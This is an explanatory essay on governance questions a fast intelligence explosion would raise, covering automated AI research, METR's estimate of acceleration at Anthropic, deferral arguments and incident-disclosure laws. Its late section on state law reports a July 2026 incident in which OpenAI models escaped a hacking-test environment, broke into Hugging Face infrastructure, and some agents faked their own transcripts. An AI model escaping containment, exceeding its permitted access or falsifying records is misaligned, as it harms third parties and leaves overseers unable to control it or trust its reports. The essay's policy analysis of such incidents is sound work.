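# Governance questions that a fast intelligence explosion would raise and few people work on

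## What a fast intelligence explosion would be

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI does most AI research and AI capabilities therefore improve much faster than before. The idea goes back to "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" (1965), in which the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that could outdo the cleverest human at every kind of intellectual work. Because designing machines is intellectual work, such a machine could design a better machine than people could, the better machine could design another, and human intelligence would soon be left far behind. Good thought the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

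The argument for a fast intelligence explosion can start from automated AI research, in which AI systems design, run and interpret the experiments that produce better AI. It no longer requires a single brilliant machine, because a model no better than a competent human researcher would be enough if a company could run enough copies of it. This might lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors, which build better ones still. Outsiders could miss much of this because it would rely on internal deployment, which is a company's own use of a model, whether or not the public can use it.

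### A century in a decade

Faster AI research matters outside the AI industry because the same systems could do other research too. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI able to substitute for human researchers would probably compress a hundred years of technological progress into ten. They measure AI research effort in human equivalents, the number of remote human researchers needed to make the same contribution. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. AI research effort grows much faster, partly because companies install more chips, which increases the computing power available for running models (inference) about 2.5-fold a year. Companies also get more work from each chip. The price of running a model at least as good as GPT-3.5 fell from $20 per million tokens (word fragments) in late 2022 to about $0.04 less than three years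 later, a fall of roughly tenfold a year. Together, these increases make the population of AI workers at a given level of ability grow 25-fold a year.

That figure dates from early 2025, and newer data support at least its 2.5-fold estimate for hardware growth. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, used chip sales to estimate that raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold over a year, while capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold. Replacing the 2.5 with 4.6 would double-count some gains, since better chips presumably account for part of the tenfold fall in cost already. The 25-fold rate also leaves out any gain from models becoming smarter.

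A 25-fold rise in AI research effort matters little while that effort is negligible, so the argument applies only once AI effort roughly equals human effort. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this will probably happen within two decades and could happen well within one. On their model, making a century of progress in a decade would require total research effort to rise about 600-fold over that decade, nearly doubling every year. The model allows for diminishing returns, both because ideas get harder to find as a field matures and because researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's work. In their conservative scenario, training runs have stopped growing and AI does not speed up its own development, but AI effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold over ten years. They allow that slow laboratory work might raise the requirement to 10,000-fold, which the growth in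 this scenario would still exceed by a factor of a thousand.

With a margin that wide, disputes about any single growth rate don't matter much. The conclusion depends mainly on the assumption that AI can take over nearly all the thinking that research involves. If humans still have to do some of that thinking, adding more AI work on the rest brings diminishing returns.

Progress would also be uneven. Mathematics and computer science could advance quickly while drug trials and particle physics waited for experiments. People and institutions would hardly speed up. To illustrate this, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. In that version, the first atomic test comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide on a reply to Khrushchev. They also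 imagine the century's technology arriving on its usual schedule while everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

### The software feedback loop

Growth in chips and ordinary human ingenuity would be enough for the conservative scenario, without AI improving AI. A faster scenario becomes possible if AI systems that do research find better algorithms, and those algorithms let the same chips run more or better AI researchers, which then find still better algorithms. This software feedback loop could in principle run on a fixed stock of hardware.

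Whether an intelligence explosion speeds up or fizzles depends on *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Suppose a field has absorbed 100 researcher-years of work so far, and a company's chips can run the equivalent of 100 researchers. Doubling the total takes another 100 researcher-years, or twelve months. The next doubling takes 200 researcher-years, and the one after that takes 400. For simplicity, assume that better software enlarges the AI workforce only at the end of each doubling.

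| *r* | AI workforce at the start of each stage | Months each stage takes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100, 400, 1,600, 6,400 | 12, 6, 3, 1.5 |
| 1 | 100, 200, 400, 800 | 12, 12, 12, 12 |
| 0.5 | 100, 141, 200, 283 | 12, 17, 24, 34 |

Each stage needs twice as much work as the one before, and the workforce grows by a factor of 2 to the power *r*, so the time per stage changes by a factor of 2 to the power (1 − *r*). If *r* is above one, the workforce grows faster than the work and the stages get shorter. If it is below one, the stages get longer, and software keeps improving but ever more slowly. At *r* = 2, any number of stages would fit within two years. No physical process could complete unlimited stages in that time, so *r* must eventually fall as software nears the limits of efficiency. Those limits may be a long way off. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite rough estimates that language models need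 about 100,000 times as much computation to learn as a human brain uses by adulthood.

They report that estimates of *r* from various fields of software are generally above one, and they put the chance of an accelerating loop at roughly even. The data don't seem to support much more confidence than that, because the estimates are based on research done by people, and the table treats labour as the only input, when AI researchers also need computing power to test their ideas.

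### How much of the research AI already does

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support tools for pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast automated AI research advances by shifting people and computing power to other uses. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, then reviewed the evidence that full automation of AI research is near. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that it will come by 2028. A simple forecasting model from METR, a Berkeley non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, projects that AI will handle over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. METR (2026) described the model in a February progress report as one researcher's simplified version of a larger forecast, the AI Futures Model. The companies have an interest in the earlier date, and the METR model extrapolates from trends that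 predate most of this year's evidence.

Evidence from inside the companies is plentiful but hard to interpret. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that each engineer contributes eight times as much code as before, but cautions that counting lines almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Tom's Hardware reported from the same disclosure that Anthropic's Claude models succeeded on 76% of the hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. It also reported that the speedup on a recurring test of making training code run faster rose from about threefold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. IFP describes an experiment on an open problem in AI safety in which AI and people each had five to seven days to propose and test their own hypotheses. Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, and two human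 researchers improved it by 23%.

Staff surveys deserve less weight. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and concluded that the report's employee survey gave little evidence about overall risk, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and METR's past research had found that people are poor at judging such things.

All of these figures concern tasks. AI could write nearly all of a company's code without speeding up progress, if writing code was never the hard part. A better test is whether models are improving faster than before, and the evidence on that was conflicting through the summer. Anthropic's benchmarking put its recent Mythos models on a steeper trend than earlier models. But according to IFP, Epoch AI, an independent institute that tracks AI trends, found no recent speedup in its own benchmark data as of August 2026.

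### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5, 2026. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks examining internal benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI usage, and held about fifteen interviews. METR accepted free tokens but no payment. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a full account of the figures.

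METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, so the last year brought gains that would earlier have taken two years. The public measurement behind this conclusion is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Scores rose at 1.9 times the old rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Adding models from every developer lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

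METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, though it thought other factors had probably helped in late 2025. It found that AI working entirely on its own could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training. Anthropic's researchers spoke of "signs of life" in that kind of work.

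Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR disclosed that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster. METR added that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be read in several ways. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR's staff also did not try the unreleased models themselves. The headline number therefore rests partly on trust in METR's judgment, and readers who want to discount it can use 1.4 instead.

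Unreleased models may explain why Epoch saw no acceleration in August. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that on public models alone one could still defend the view that Mythos was a one-off jump and the underlying pace had not changed, but that view is much harder to hold once internal models are included. Epoch's newest public data point also suggests acceleration. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on November 9, scored 174 on Epoch's index against a previous record of 169, which is above the trend, though they note that this is just one data point.

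Doubling the pace of progress takes far more than doubling researchers' output, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. (Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.) Capabilities come from software progress multiplied by training compute. If compute grows at its old rate while capabilities advance twice as fast, software progress must have sped up by more than a factor of two, perhaps two to three times. Software progress needs both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, output varies with the square root of labour, and a two- to threefold gain takes four to nine times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Cotra's final guess is about tenfold, equivalent to each researcher working ten times as fast. Anthropic staff informally report a similar speedup, twelvefold, but METR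 warned about such self-reports in May. The tenfold figure is best read as what METR's estimate implies under simple assumptions, since nobody has measured it.

The estimate has practical consequences because Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration, which it defines as progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI as the plausible cause. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that METR, using figures in the private version of the same document, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one leading indicator. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning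 threshold. Cotra thinks Anthropic has now passed the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its automated ones. In August, the most bullish of them had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

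### Reasons for doubt

The objection with the best theory behind it is that a shortage of computing power would slow the explosion. Researchers test ideas by training models, and a thousand brilliant AI researchers sharing one small cluster would spend most of their time waiting to use it. Economists who hold the strong form of this view expect extra labour to achieve very little without extra chips. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, replies that labour has already produced a roughly twofold speedup, which rules out the strong form. A weaker form could still be true, with compute starting to limit progress at a threefold or fivefold speedup. Some algorithms may also prove useful only in training runs larger than any yet attempted, in which case software progress would have to wait for hardware. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR saw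 no obvious bottleneck over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't judge how thoroughly METR looked for one.

Davidson separates two conclusions that people tend to conflate. Davidson takes METR's report, at face value, as strong evidence that full automation of AI research is closer than it seemed. The report is only moderate evidence that progress would keep accelerating after full automation, even on a fixed stock of chips, because it shows better models supplying a great deal of research labour but shows much less about how far labour can go without more hardware. We can therefore infer rather little about *r* (see the table above) from the doubling at Anthropic.

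IFP raises the possibility that full automation would be just enough to keep capabilities on their present trend, because ideas are getting harder to find and finding them would take all the extra labour. If METR is right about the cause, partial automation has already pushed progress above trend at one company for one year.

Data could run short as well, and skill may not carry over from tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and much of programming, to tasks whose answers are hard to judge quickly. The second worry also applies to the evidence, because METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, on benchmarks where Anthropic's models are approaching the maximum score. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude from METR's tests of public models that the relevant abilities are also getting harder to measure.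 Anthropic's results on loosely specified work are evidence against this worry, since they improved as fast as anything in its disclosure. But those tasks came from one company's engineers, and finishing a vague assignment takes a different skill from judging which research direction deserves six months and a large share of the chips.

Another objection to the century-in-a-decade claim is that most technology has to work in the physical world. MacAskill and Moorhouse answer that overall progress is an average, so fast progress in fields that need few experiments could raise it, and that abundant thinking would make each experiment more informative. This reply is decent for science but weaker for anything that people must build, license and install before it changes their lives. A decade could be too short for those things.

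### Decisions that would arrive early

Legislatures would fall behind even if the acceleration were much smaller than a century of progress in a decade. It might make sense to defer some of the resulting problems until more capable and trustworthy AI can help solve them. Others would come up before such help existed, or would close off options while people waited.

The most immediate questions are what companies must disclose about automated AI research when their strongest models are only used internally, and whether governments should be able to ban, license or pace that research. If robots and automated factories start building more of themselves, this could cause an industrial explosion, a rapid growth in physical production. Somebody would then have to decide who may build such factories, where, and under what limits.

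AI systems that act in the economy raise the question of whether they should have legal personhood, the capacity to hold legal rights and duties, such as owning property, making contracts and suing. Some US states are already legislating against it, while some scholars propose granting AI systems parts of it, either to make them easier to deal with or because some of them may be digital minds, with experiences or interests that matter morally. These systems could also persuade people on a large scale or help them reason better. Either could cause epistemic disruption, which means large changes, good or bad, in how people and institutions form beliefs.

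Cheap robots and abundant energy would also make places valuable that few people now fight over. The Outer Space Treaty bars states from claiming sovereignty over the Moon or the asteroids but leaves unclear who may keep what they mine there. The deep seabed has a separate legal regime with its own disputes. Companies are also planning orbital data centres, which are solar-powered satellites that carry AI chips. These would put some of the computing behind an intelligence explosion outside the jurisdiction of any local planning authority.

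## Which problems can wait for more capable AI

Someone could expect an intelligence explosion and still see no point in drafting rules for asteroid mines or robot factories now. The argument is that if superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) is misaligned, meaning it doesn't pursue the goals its makers intended, it will take over and the rules won't matter. If it is aligned, people can ask it for better rules than any committee could write today. On this view, alignment is the only problem worth preparing for, and the others could wait until AI can help with them.

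In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider the objection that these problems can wait for more capable AI, and they accept part of it. If AI is about to become much better at finding drugs, a chemist who screens candidates by hand today mainly helps patients who fall ill before that happens, and the chemist's contribution is a tiny part of the total afterwards. They would also leave most work on nanotechnology and on technology for reshaping human preferences until later, because they expect both to come late in the explosion. They still want a few people to build up expertise in these areas, since either technology could affect other problems.

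These problems can wait because more capable AI will be available to help before they arise, or because work done later can fully replace work done now. Many governance problems fail one of those conditions.

### Problems that arrive before the help

The dilemma leaves out a period in which AI is powerful enough to cause problems but not capable or trusted enough to solve them. AI could change how a whole society forms its beliefs before anyone can use AI to govern that change well. A small group could also use moderately capable AI to seize a country or an AI company. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to arrive earlier than an AI takeover, because it is easier for AI systems to help people who already hold power than to act against everyone. Building a wiser AI later would not solve the problem, since the people who had seized power would control it.

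Governments can sometimes delay a problem instead of rushing to solve it. For example, they could agree that nobody should send settlement probes beyond the Solar System for now, or not without wide approval. That would leave time to get AI advice on who should settle what.

The economist Robin Hanson has criticised a much broader version of this idea, the "long reflection", in which humanity holds off irreversible choices while it thinks. *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* quotes his argument that small local choices add up within a few decades to changes that nobody could reverse except at enormous cost. Preventing such changes for centuries, on this argument, would take global coordination far stronger and more intrusive than preventing a nuclear war or a pandemic. This is a good objection to freezing everything, but it has less force against a ban on one conspicuous activity that few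 organisations could attempt.

### Slow institutions and lasting rules

Suppose a treaty takes five years to negotiate. If technology advances ten times as fast as usual, fifty years' worth of ordinary technical change would happen during the talks. That would be like starting negotiations in 1975, before the web, GPS and gene editing, and signing the treaty in 2025. Delegates would have to finish in six months to limit the change to five years' worth. AI could draft and translate the text in minutes, but ministers would still have to agree to it and parliaments would still have to ratify it.

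If humans stay in charge, officials will still make important decisions after superintelligence exists, and they may not be able to learn the background during the explosion. Stefan Torges, who writes for Forethought, the research group that published MacAskill and Moorhouse's paper, says that "AI can speed up learning, but it cannot speed up becoming." The people in charge at the start could well be there throughout, because political terms last years and replacing a chief executive can take months or longer.

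Some rules also outlast the conditions in which people made them. The norms that countries are now setting on autonomous weapons could affect how many drones they build later. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that the last significant international agreement on outer space has barely changed in nearly sixty years.

That durability is also the best reason to be wary of early rules. The people who would write rules for digital minds or self-expanding factories know little about either, and a bad rule could last as long as a good one. Partial compliance can also make things worse. Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024) suggests a possible norm that growth and innovation should never run at more than about five times their 2023 pace, but recommends checking whether any such norm would backfire without full support. This one might, because if only cautious countries followed it, reckless ones would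 take the lead.

Waiting doesn't avoid the problem, however, because norms form whether or not anyone has thought about them. A commenter on *Which questions can’t we punt?*, a February 2026 memo on the Effective Altruism Forum, says the best reason to work on AI welfare now is to keep bad norms from becoming permanent.

If-then rules are a partial answer. People agree on them in advance, but they take effect only when a stated threshold is crossed, which could be AI automating half the work of machine learning researchers. But somebody has to determine whether the threshold has been crossed, and it is still unclear whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. If a law had depended on the answer, its application would still be in dispute, and by the time everyone agreed, it might be too late for the response to help. An if-then rule therefore needs a trigger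 well short of the danger and a first response mild enough that a false alarm does little harm.

### Bargains behind a veil of ignorance

Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win the race to superintelligence. The United States and China, for example, could each promise to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits if it wins. They face a real version of the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment in which people choose the principles of a society without knowing their own place in it.

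Whether such a deal appeals to them depends on how they value resources. Suppose value rises with the square root of resources, so that the first tenth of the world's wealth matters much more than the last. A country with a 20% chance of winning everything and an 80% chance of getting nothing has an expected value of 0.20, while a guaranteed 20% share is worth the square root of 0.2, or about 0.45. The stronger side also gains, because a guaranteed 80% share is worth about 0.89 and an 80% chance of everything is worth 0.80.

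Under the same assumption, a side with probability *p* of winning would accept any guaranteed share above *p* squared. The two sides can bargain over whatever remains after both minimums are met.

| Stronger side's chance of winning | Least it would accept | Least the weaker side would accept | Left to bargain over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 80% | 64% | 4% | 32% |
| 95% | 90.25% | 0.25% | 9.5% |

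The room for agreement shrinks as it becomes clearer who will win, and disappears once the winner is certain. It may already be shrinking. In October, Forethought estimated that the United States had about nine times as much computing power for AI as China, though nobody knows how to convert that into a chance of winning.

The argument for a bargain depends heavily on the square root. If value is proportional to resources, the gamble and the guarantee are worth the same, and neither side gains from a bargain. A leader who wants domination for its own sake would rather gamble. The argument is strongest for governments that mainly want their citizens to be safe and rich, since a fifth of an enormous economy would provide that.

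Enforcement is even harder. Once a country has won, handing over the promised 20% would take it from 1.00 to 0.89 on this scale, and no one is strong enough to make it keep the promise. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that such credible commitments are very hard to make and hope that AI can help. Forethought thinks even a promise of doubtful enforceability has some value. Congress could pass a law pledging that the United States won't use powerful AI to violate other countries' sovereignty through military force or superhuman persuasion. This would probably make a future government somewhat more likely to comply, but a rival would be foolish to stop racing because of it.

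The domestic version looks easier. Nearly all Americans might agree today that no tiny group should be able to take complete control of the government. Once it is clear who could take control, those people will have a reason to resist new limits and more power to do so. If limits already exist by then, courts and agencies can start enforcing them.

### Improving the help itself

Even someone who expects AI to solve most problems has reason to care when its advice arrives, what it is like and who can get it. Researchers can bring useful advice forward by collecting specialist data, framing questions precisely and building software that lets models work on them. Getting advice a few months sooner could matter a great deal if it then arrives before the problem does. Governments can remove their own obstacles to using AI. In early 2025, civil servants in sensitive American and British jobs could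 not easily use the best models available to the public. Permission alone may not be enough, since officials already choose advisers partly for loyalty and may ignore good advice they dislike.

An AI adviser's character matters too. It could flatter a politician and help with any scheme for personal advantage, or challenge the politician's assumptions and refuse the worst schemes. Forethought's *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence* proposes an independent organisation to test models for traits such as honesty in reasoning and to hold developers to their own published standards. It also proposes benchmarks and training data to make AI better at large strategic questions. Access is also important, because if only company executives or one country's leaders had superintelligent advice, everyone else would struggle to hold them to account.

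The argument for deferral is weakest for these measures, because they make deferral itself work better. Another commenter on *Which questions can’t we punt?* goes further and wonders whether Forethought should do strategy research at all, instead of trying very hard to make the handover to AI go well. The commenter also suggests that the two may not be so different, because doing some of the research yourself teaches you what good work looks like, just as it is easier to hire for a job you know how to do.

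*The Long (Self-)Correction* is more pessimistic about the handover. It argues that humans are not safe overseers or alignment targets for powerful AI, so even an aligned AI that sincerely helped people think might not lead to a good outcome. Some questions may also belong to people even if AI could answer them well. For example, an AI could propose a fair division of the asteroids, but it couldn't consent to one on anybody's behalf. *What would adults in the room know about AI risk?* draws this distinction and warns of errors in both directions.

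### How heavily to discount early work

*Which questions can't we punt?* makes the most developed case for waiting. It argues that there are more open questions than people to work on them, and that AI will eventually give humanity perhaps a hundred times its present capacity for strategic research. The memo's guess is that this is about five years away, with a range of 1.5 to 15. It therefore recommends that researchers concentrate on decisions that come before then and assume that later questions can wait unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise. It would postpone most work on space governance, on legal systems for living with superintelligent agents, and on details of AI welfare such as how companies should respond to models' self-reports. It still recommends a little work on each, in case its judgement about timing is wrong.

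One reply is that this reasoning is sound but the effect is overstated. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI does over a hundred times as much work on a topic before anyone needs it, and a 50% chance that no extra help comes. Work done today is then worth about half as much as it would be if help were never coming. At a 90% chance of help, it is worth about a tenth. Opportunities often differ in value by more than a factor of two, so a halving shouldn't rule a topic out. If each doubling of effort on a topic adds the same value, people should be divided among equally important topics in proportion to the chance that help doesn't come. For every 100 people on a topic that AI will certainly not help with in time, there should be 50 on a topic with a 50% chance of help and ten on one with a 90% chance.

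A defender of the memo accepts the arithmetic but disputes the odds, arguing that people before the Industrial Revolution could reasonably have predicted that the capacity for thinking about space would grow greatly before anyone reached the Moon. The critic replies that odds of 90% are hard to justify for many topics, because the best tools may be unavailable to outsiders, people may need the analysis early so that they have time to absorb it, and AI may improve at engineering long before it improves at philosophy.

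METR's findings at Anthropic give the critic some support, because they concern well-specified tasks, and questions of law and ethics are rarely well specified. Some of the models were also unavailable to the public. A discount of half or more still seems reasonable for topics that need only thinking. It should be much smaller for building coalitions or setting up disease monitoring, where a shortage of ideas isn't what causes the delay.

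### Alignment and the limits of foresight

The first half of the original dilemma remains: if misaligned AI takes over, work on the other problems is wasted. MacAskill, quoted in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, puts the risk of takeover at about 1% to 40% and favours pushing on many measures at once. Raising the risk from 1% to 40% cuts the expected value of work on the other problems by about two fifths, which is modest given how uncertain any estimate of that value is. At 90%, the risk some of the paper's critics believe in, it falls by about nine tenths. Those critics mostly want to stop the development of superintelligence, so for them the questions about disclosing and restricting automated AI research would matter even more, while the rest could wait.

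Forecasts of such a strange period may also be too poor to act on. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that nobody in 1925 could have foreseen many of the century's main problems. They recommend improving decision-making in general and taking specific measures that look good across many possible futures. *Which questions can't we punt?* similarly advises against planning past a "foresight horizon", and doubts that anyone can reason backwards from a distant future to what should happen now. A speaker in Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* points out that AI forecasting favours narrow yes-or-no questions, and suggests testing whole worldviews against sets of indicators chosen in advance. Such tests would at least show people sooner which plans to drop.

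In 1925, governments signed the Geneva Protocol against chemical and bacteriological weapons, before bacteriological weapons had played much part in any war. Italy ratified it and then used mustard gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s, but the protocol is still in force. People can sometimes write a useful rule about a technology they barely understand, if the rule is narrow and they already know what they want to prevent.

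MacAskill and Moorhouse compare preparation to home insurance, which you have to buy before a fire starts. The comparison works for preparation that does little harm if the explosion never comes, such as research, training and draft rules. It works less well for a binding treaty, which may restrict useful activity for decades.

### Tests for early preparation

*Which questions can’t we punt?* suggests imagining yourself one year into an intelligence explosion that has gone badly wrong, and asking what you wish you had understood earlier. Some more specific tests are:

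1. Will the problem arrive before AI advice that the people in charge can obtain and would actually follow?
2. What becomes impossible if everyone waits? It could be a bargain that depends on not knowing the winner, or a limit that a future interest group would block.
3. Which step takes the longest, and could AI shorten it? AI can speed up research far more easily than ratification or elections.
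4. What is the chance that later work will make today's work redundant, and is today's work still worth doing after that discount?
5. If the rule turns out to be wrong, or only half the world obeys it, how bad is the result and who can change it?

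## Laws that would make companies disclose automated AI research

Every later decision about automated AI research, from funding it to banning it, depends on someone outside the companies knowing how far it has gone. A disclosure law would provide that information, and if the law turned out badly, a legislature could repeal it without much lasting harm. At present, outsiders know mostly what the companies choose to publish. A company can train a model and set thousands of copies to work on its successor without releasing it to customers. Most AI rules take effect on public release, so they would apply to that model late or never.

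Requiring disclosure at release made sense when a model could do little harm before customers had it. During an intelligence explosion, companies might use their strongest models internally for months before releasing them, so a report filed at release would describe research that had already finished. Even basic technical questions are hard for outsiders to answer. IFP gives the example of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a training method in which a model practises on problems whose answers a computer can check. The method has driven much of the recent progress in AI, but few people outside the companies know how its gains grow with scale.

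### Five kinds of information

In August 2026, IFP sorted what outsiders would need to know into five kinds.

| Kind of information | Examples | Who should act, according to IFP |
|---|---|---|
| General capabilities and the science of AI | How internal models do on long, messy tasks; how much each type of training contributes | Companies, voluntarily |
| Capabilities needed for AI research | Tests of coding, of choosing and running experiments, of managing a research team | Companies, voluntarily |
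| The company's own automation | Research staff, computing power spent on experiments that AI designed, how often people review AI's work, the gap between internal and public models | Companies, voluntarily |
| Risk management and incidents | The company's risk framework, what it does to apply it, and what has gone wrong | Congress, by law |
| Model behaviour specifications | The document setting out the values and rules a company trains its model to follow | Congress, by law |

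A regulator would be able to tell that an intelligence explosion was starting from a company's figures on how much of its own AI research it has automated. US federal and state law requires companies to publish almost none of those figures, or of the other information whose disclosure IFP would leave voluntary. IFP wants employees and industry bodies to press companies to resume publishing the kind of detail OpenAI gave in 2020 about GPT-3's design, data and training.

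The paper gives weak reasons for stopping short of a legal duty. It says that details of new breakthroughs could help foreign companies, and it generally favors policies that impose little burden if automated research turns out to be harmless. But it also argues that the public interest in a company's automation is extraordinary and outweighs commercial sensitivity, which is nearly an argument for a mandate. A better reason for caution is that nobody has settled how to measure this automation, and a statute could lock in poor metrics for years.

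If disclosure is voluntary, the company furthest ahead may have the most reason to keep quiet. A legal duty to report confidentially to the government would avoid some of this problem. IFP accepts that some sensitive information should go only to the government, and figures on how much AI research is automated seem to fit that category.

Disclosure of behaviour specifications would be easier to require, since OpenAI and Anthropic already publish theirs. These specifications matter because a model that does AI research helps shape its successors, and outsiders can judge its behaviour only if they know what its developer intended.

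### An incident that state law would have missed

In July 2026, during an internal test of hacking ability, several OpenAI models escaped their test environment and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says the model mainly responsible was an internal one that OpenAI said it did not intend to release. OpenAI disclosed the breach, but according to IFP, neither of the two main state laws on advanced AI would have required it to.

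California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. According to METR's reference guide, the commitments in a developer's framework are legally binding, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Developers must also send the state quarterly summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use of their models. Brookings expects the law to work as a national standard because most major AI companies operate in California. New York's RAISE Act is similar. Both laws require frameworks to cover internally deployed models, but neither requires disclosure specific to automated AI research.

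How the laws came about helps explain the gap. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills with foreign rules, finds that the most ambitious state proposals failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice passed. Companies did not usually publish how much of their research AI does, so legislators had no such practice to write into law.

SB 53 also defines a reportable incident narrowly. Theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and loss of control of a model count only if they cause death or bodily injury. Another category covers catastrophic harm on the scale of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The last category covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, but only if the deception "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Some of the agents in July faked their own transcripts,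 so a lawyer could argue that this category applied. But the Institute for Law & AI points out that no developer can confidently make that judgement, and a company unsure whether it must report will often decide that it needn't. IFP's claim that the law would not have required disclosure is therefore probably right in practice, though it may be a little too strong in theory.

The quarterly summaries cover whatever assessments the developer chooses to carry out, so a company that looks less closely at its internal use has less to report to the state. The public sees only annual totals of incidents.

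California's governor has since ordered state agencies to recommend a definition that covers breaches like the one in July. The Institute for Law & AI wants the law to list observable events, such as a model circumventing its developer's controls or carrying out a cyberattack on its own, and to make them reportable whether or not anyone is hurt. It also wants the duty to report to depend on the developer instead of the model. SB 53 covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and public data do not show whether the internal model in July was above that threshold. Better algorithms will soon let companies build more capable models below it. The institute also proposes reports of near misses, state powers to investigate, and fuller quarterly reports on developing risks in place of the summaries.

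### Two bills in Congress

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House the week news of the breach came out. In a press release from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who worked on the bill, a supporter of the bill called the breach the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors." Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, had introduced the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) there a month earlier. His office's *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act* gives AI's growing ability to speed up its own development as one of the reasons for the bill.

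| | FRONTIER Act | AI Incident Reporting Act |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, released or not | Designated by the Secretary of Commerce, mainly by capability, released or not |
| Routine disclosure | Published risk framework, yearly outside audit, confidential summary of internal-use risks about every three months | None |
| Deadline for incidents | 72 hours, or 24 hours to the police if lives are in immediate danger | 7 days, sooner if serious harm is imminent or under way |
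| Loss of control | Reportable without any injury | Attempts to evade human control are reportable |
| Faster AI research | Not mentioned | Reportable under certain conditions |
| Near misses | Not mentioned | Reportable if only luck prevented serious harm |
| Who sees the reports | Commerce Department and any state attorney general who opts in; Congress and the President get yearly totals | Commerce Department, other agencies and congressional leaders |
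| Largest civil penalty for breaking the disclosure and reporting rules | $1 million per violation per day | $2 million per violation per day |

The FRONTIER Act is much better than SB 53 on incidents because it drops the condition that someone must have been hurt before a developer has to report theft of weights or loss of control. Under the Act, OpenAI would almost certainly have had to report the July breach within 72 hours if one of the models involved exceeded the computing threshold. The framework must explain how the developer decides whether to use a model internally, as well as whether to release it. For the very largest developers, licensed outside verifiers would also assess internal use and report at least every six months.

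The bill is weaker on automated research than it looks. Its quarterly summaries cover "catastrophic risks arising from internal use", which the bill defines as risks of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage from a single incident in which a model helps with weapons, commits a serious crime without human oversight, or evades control. Doubling the speed of AI research doesn't meet that definition, so a company could go from partial to nearly full automation and leave it out of the summary, as long as it concluded that the listed risks were still low.

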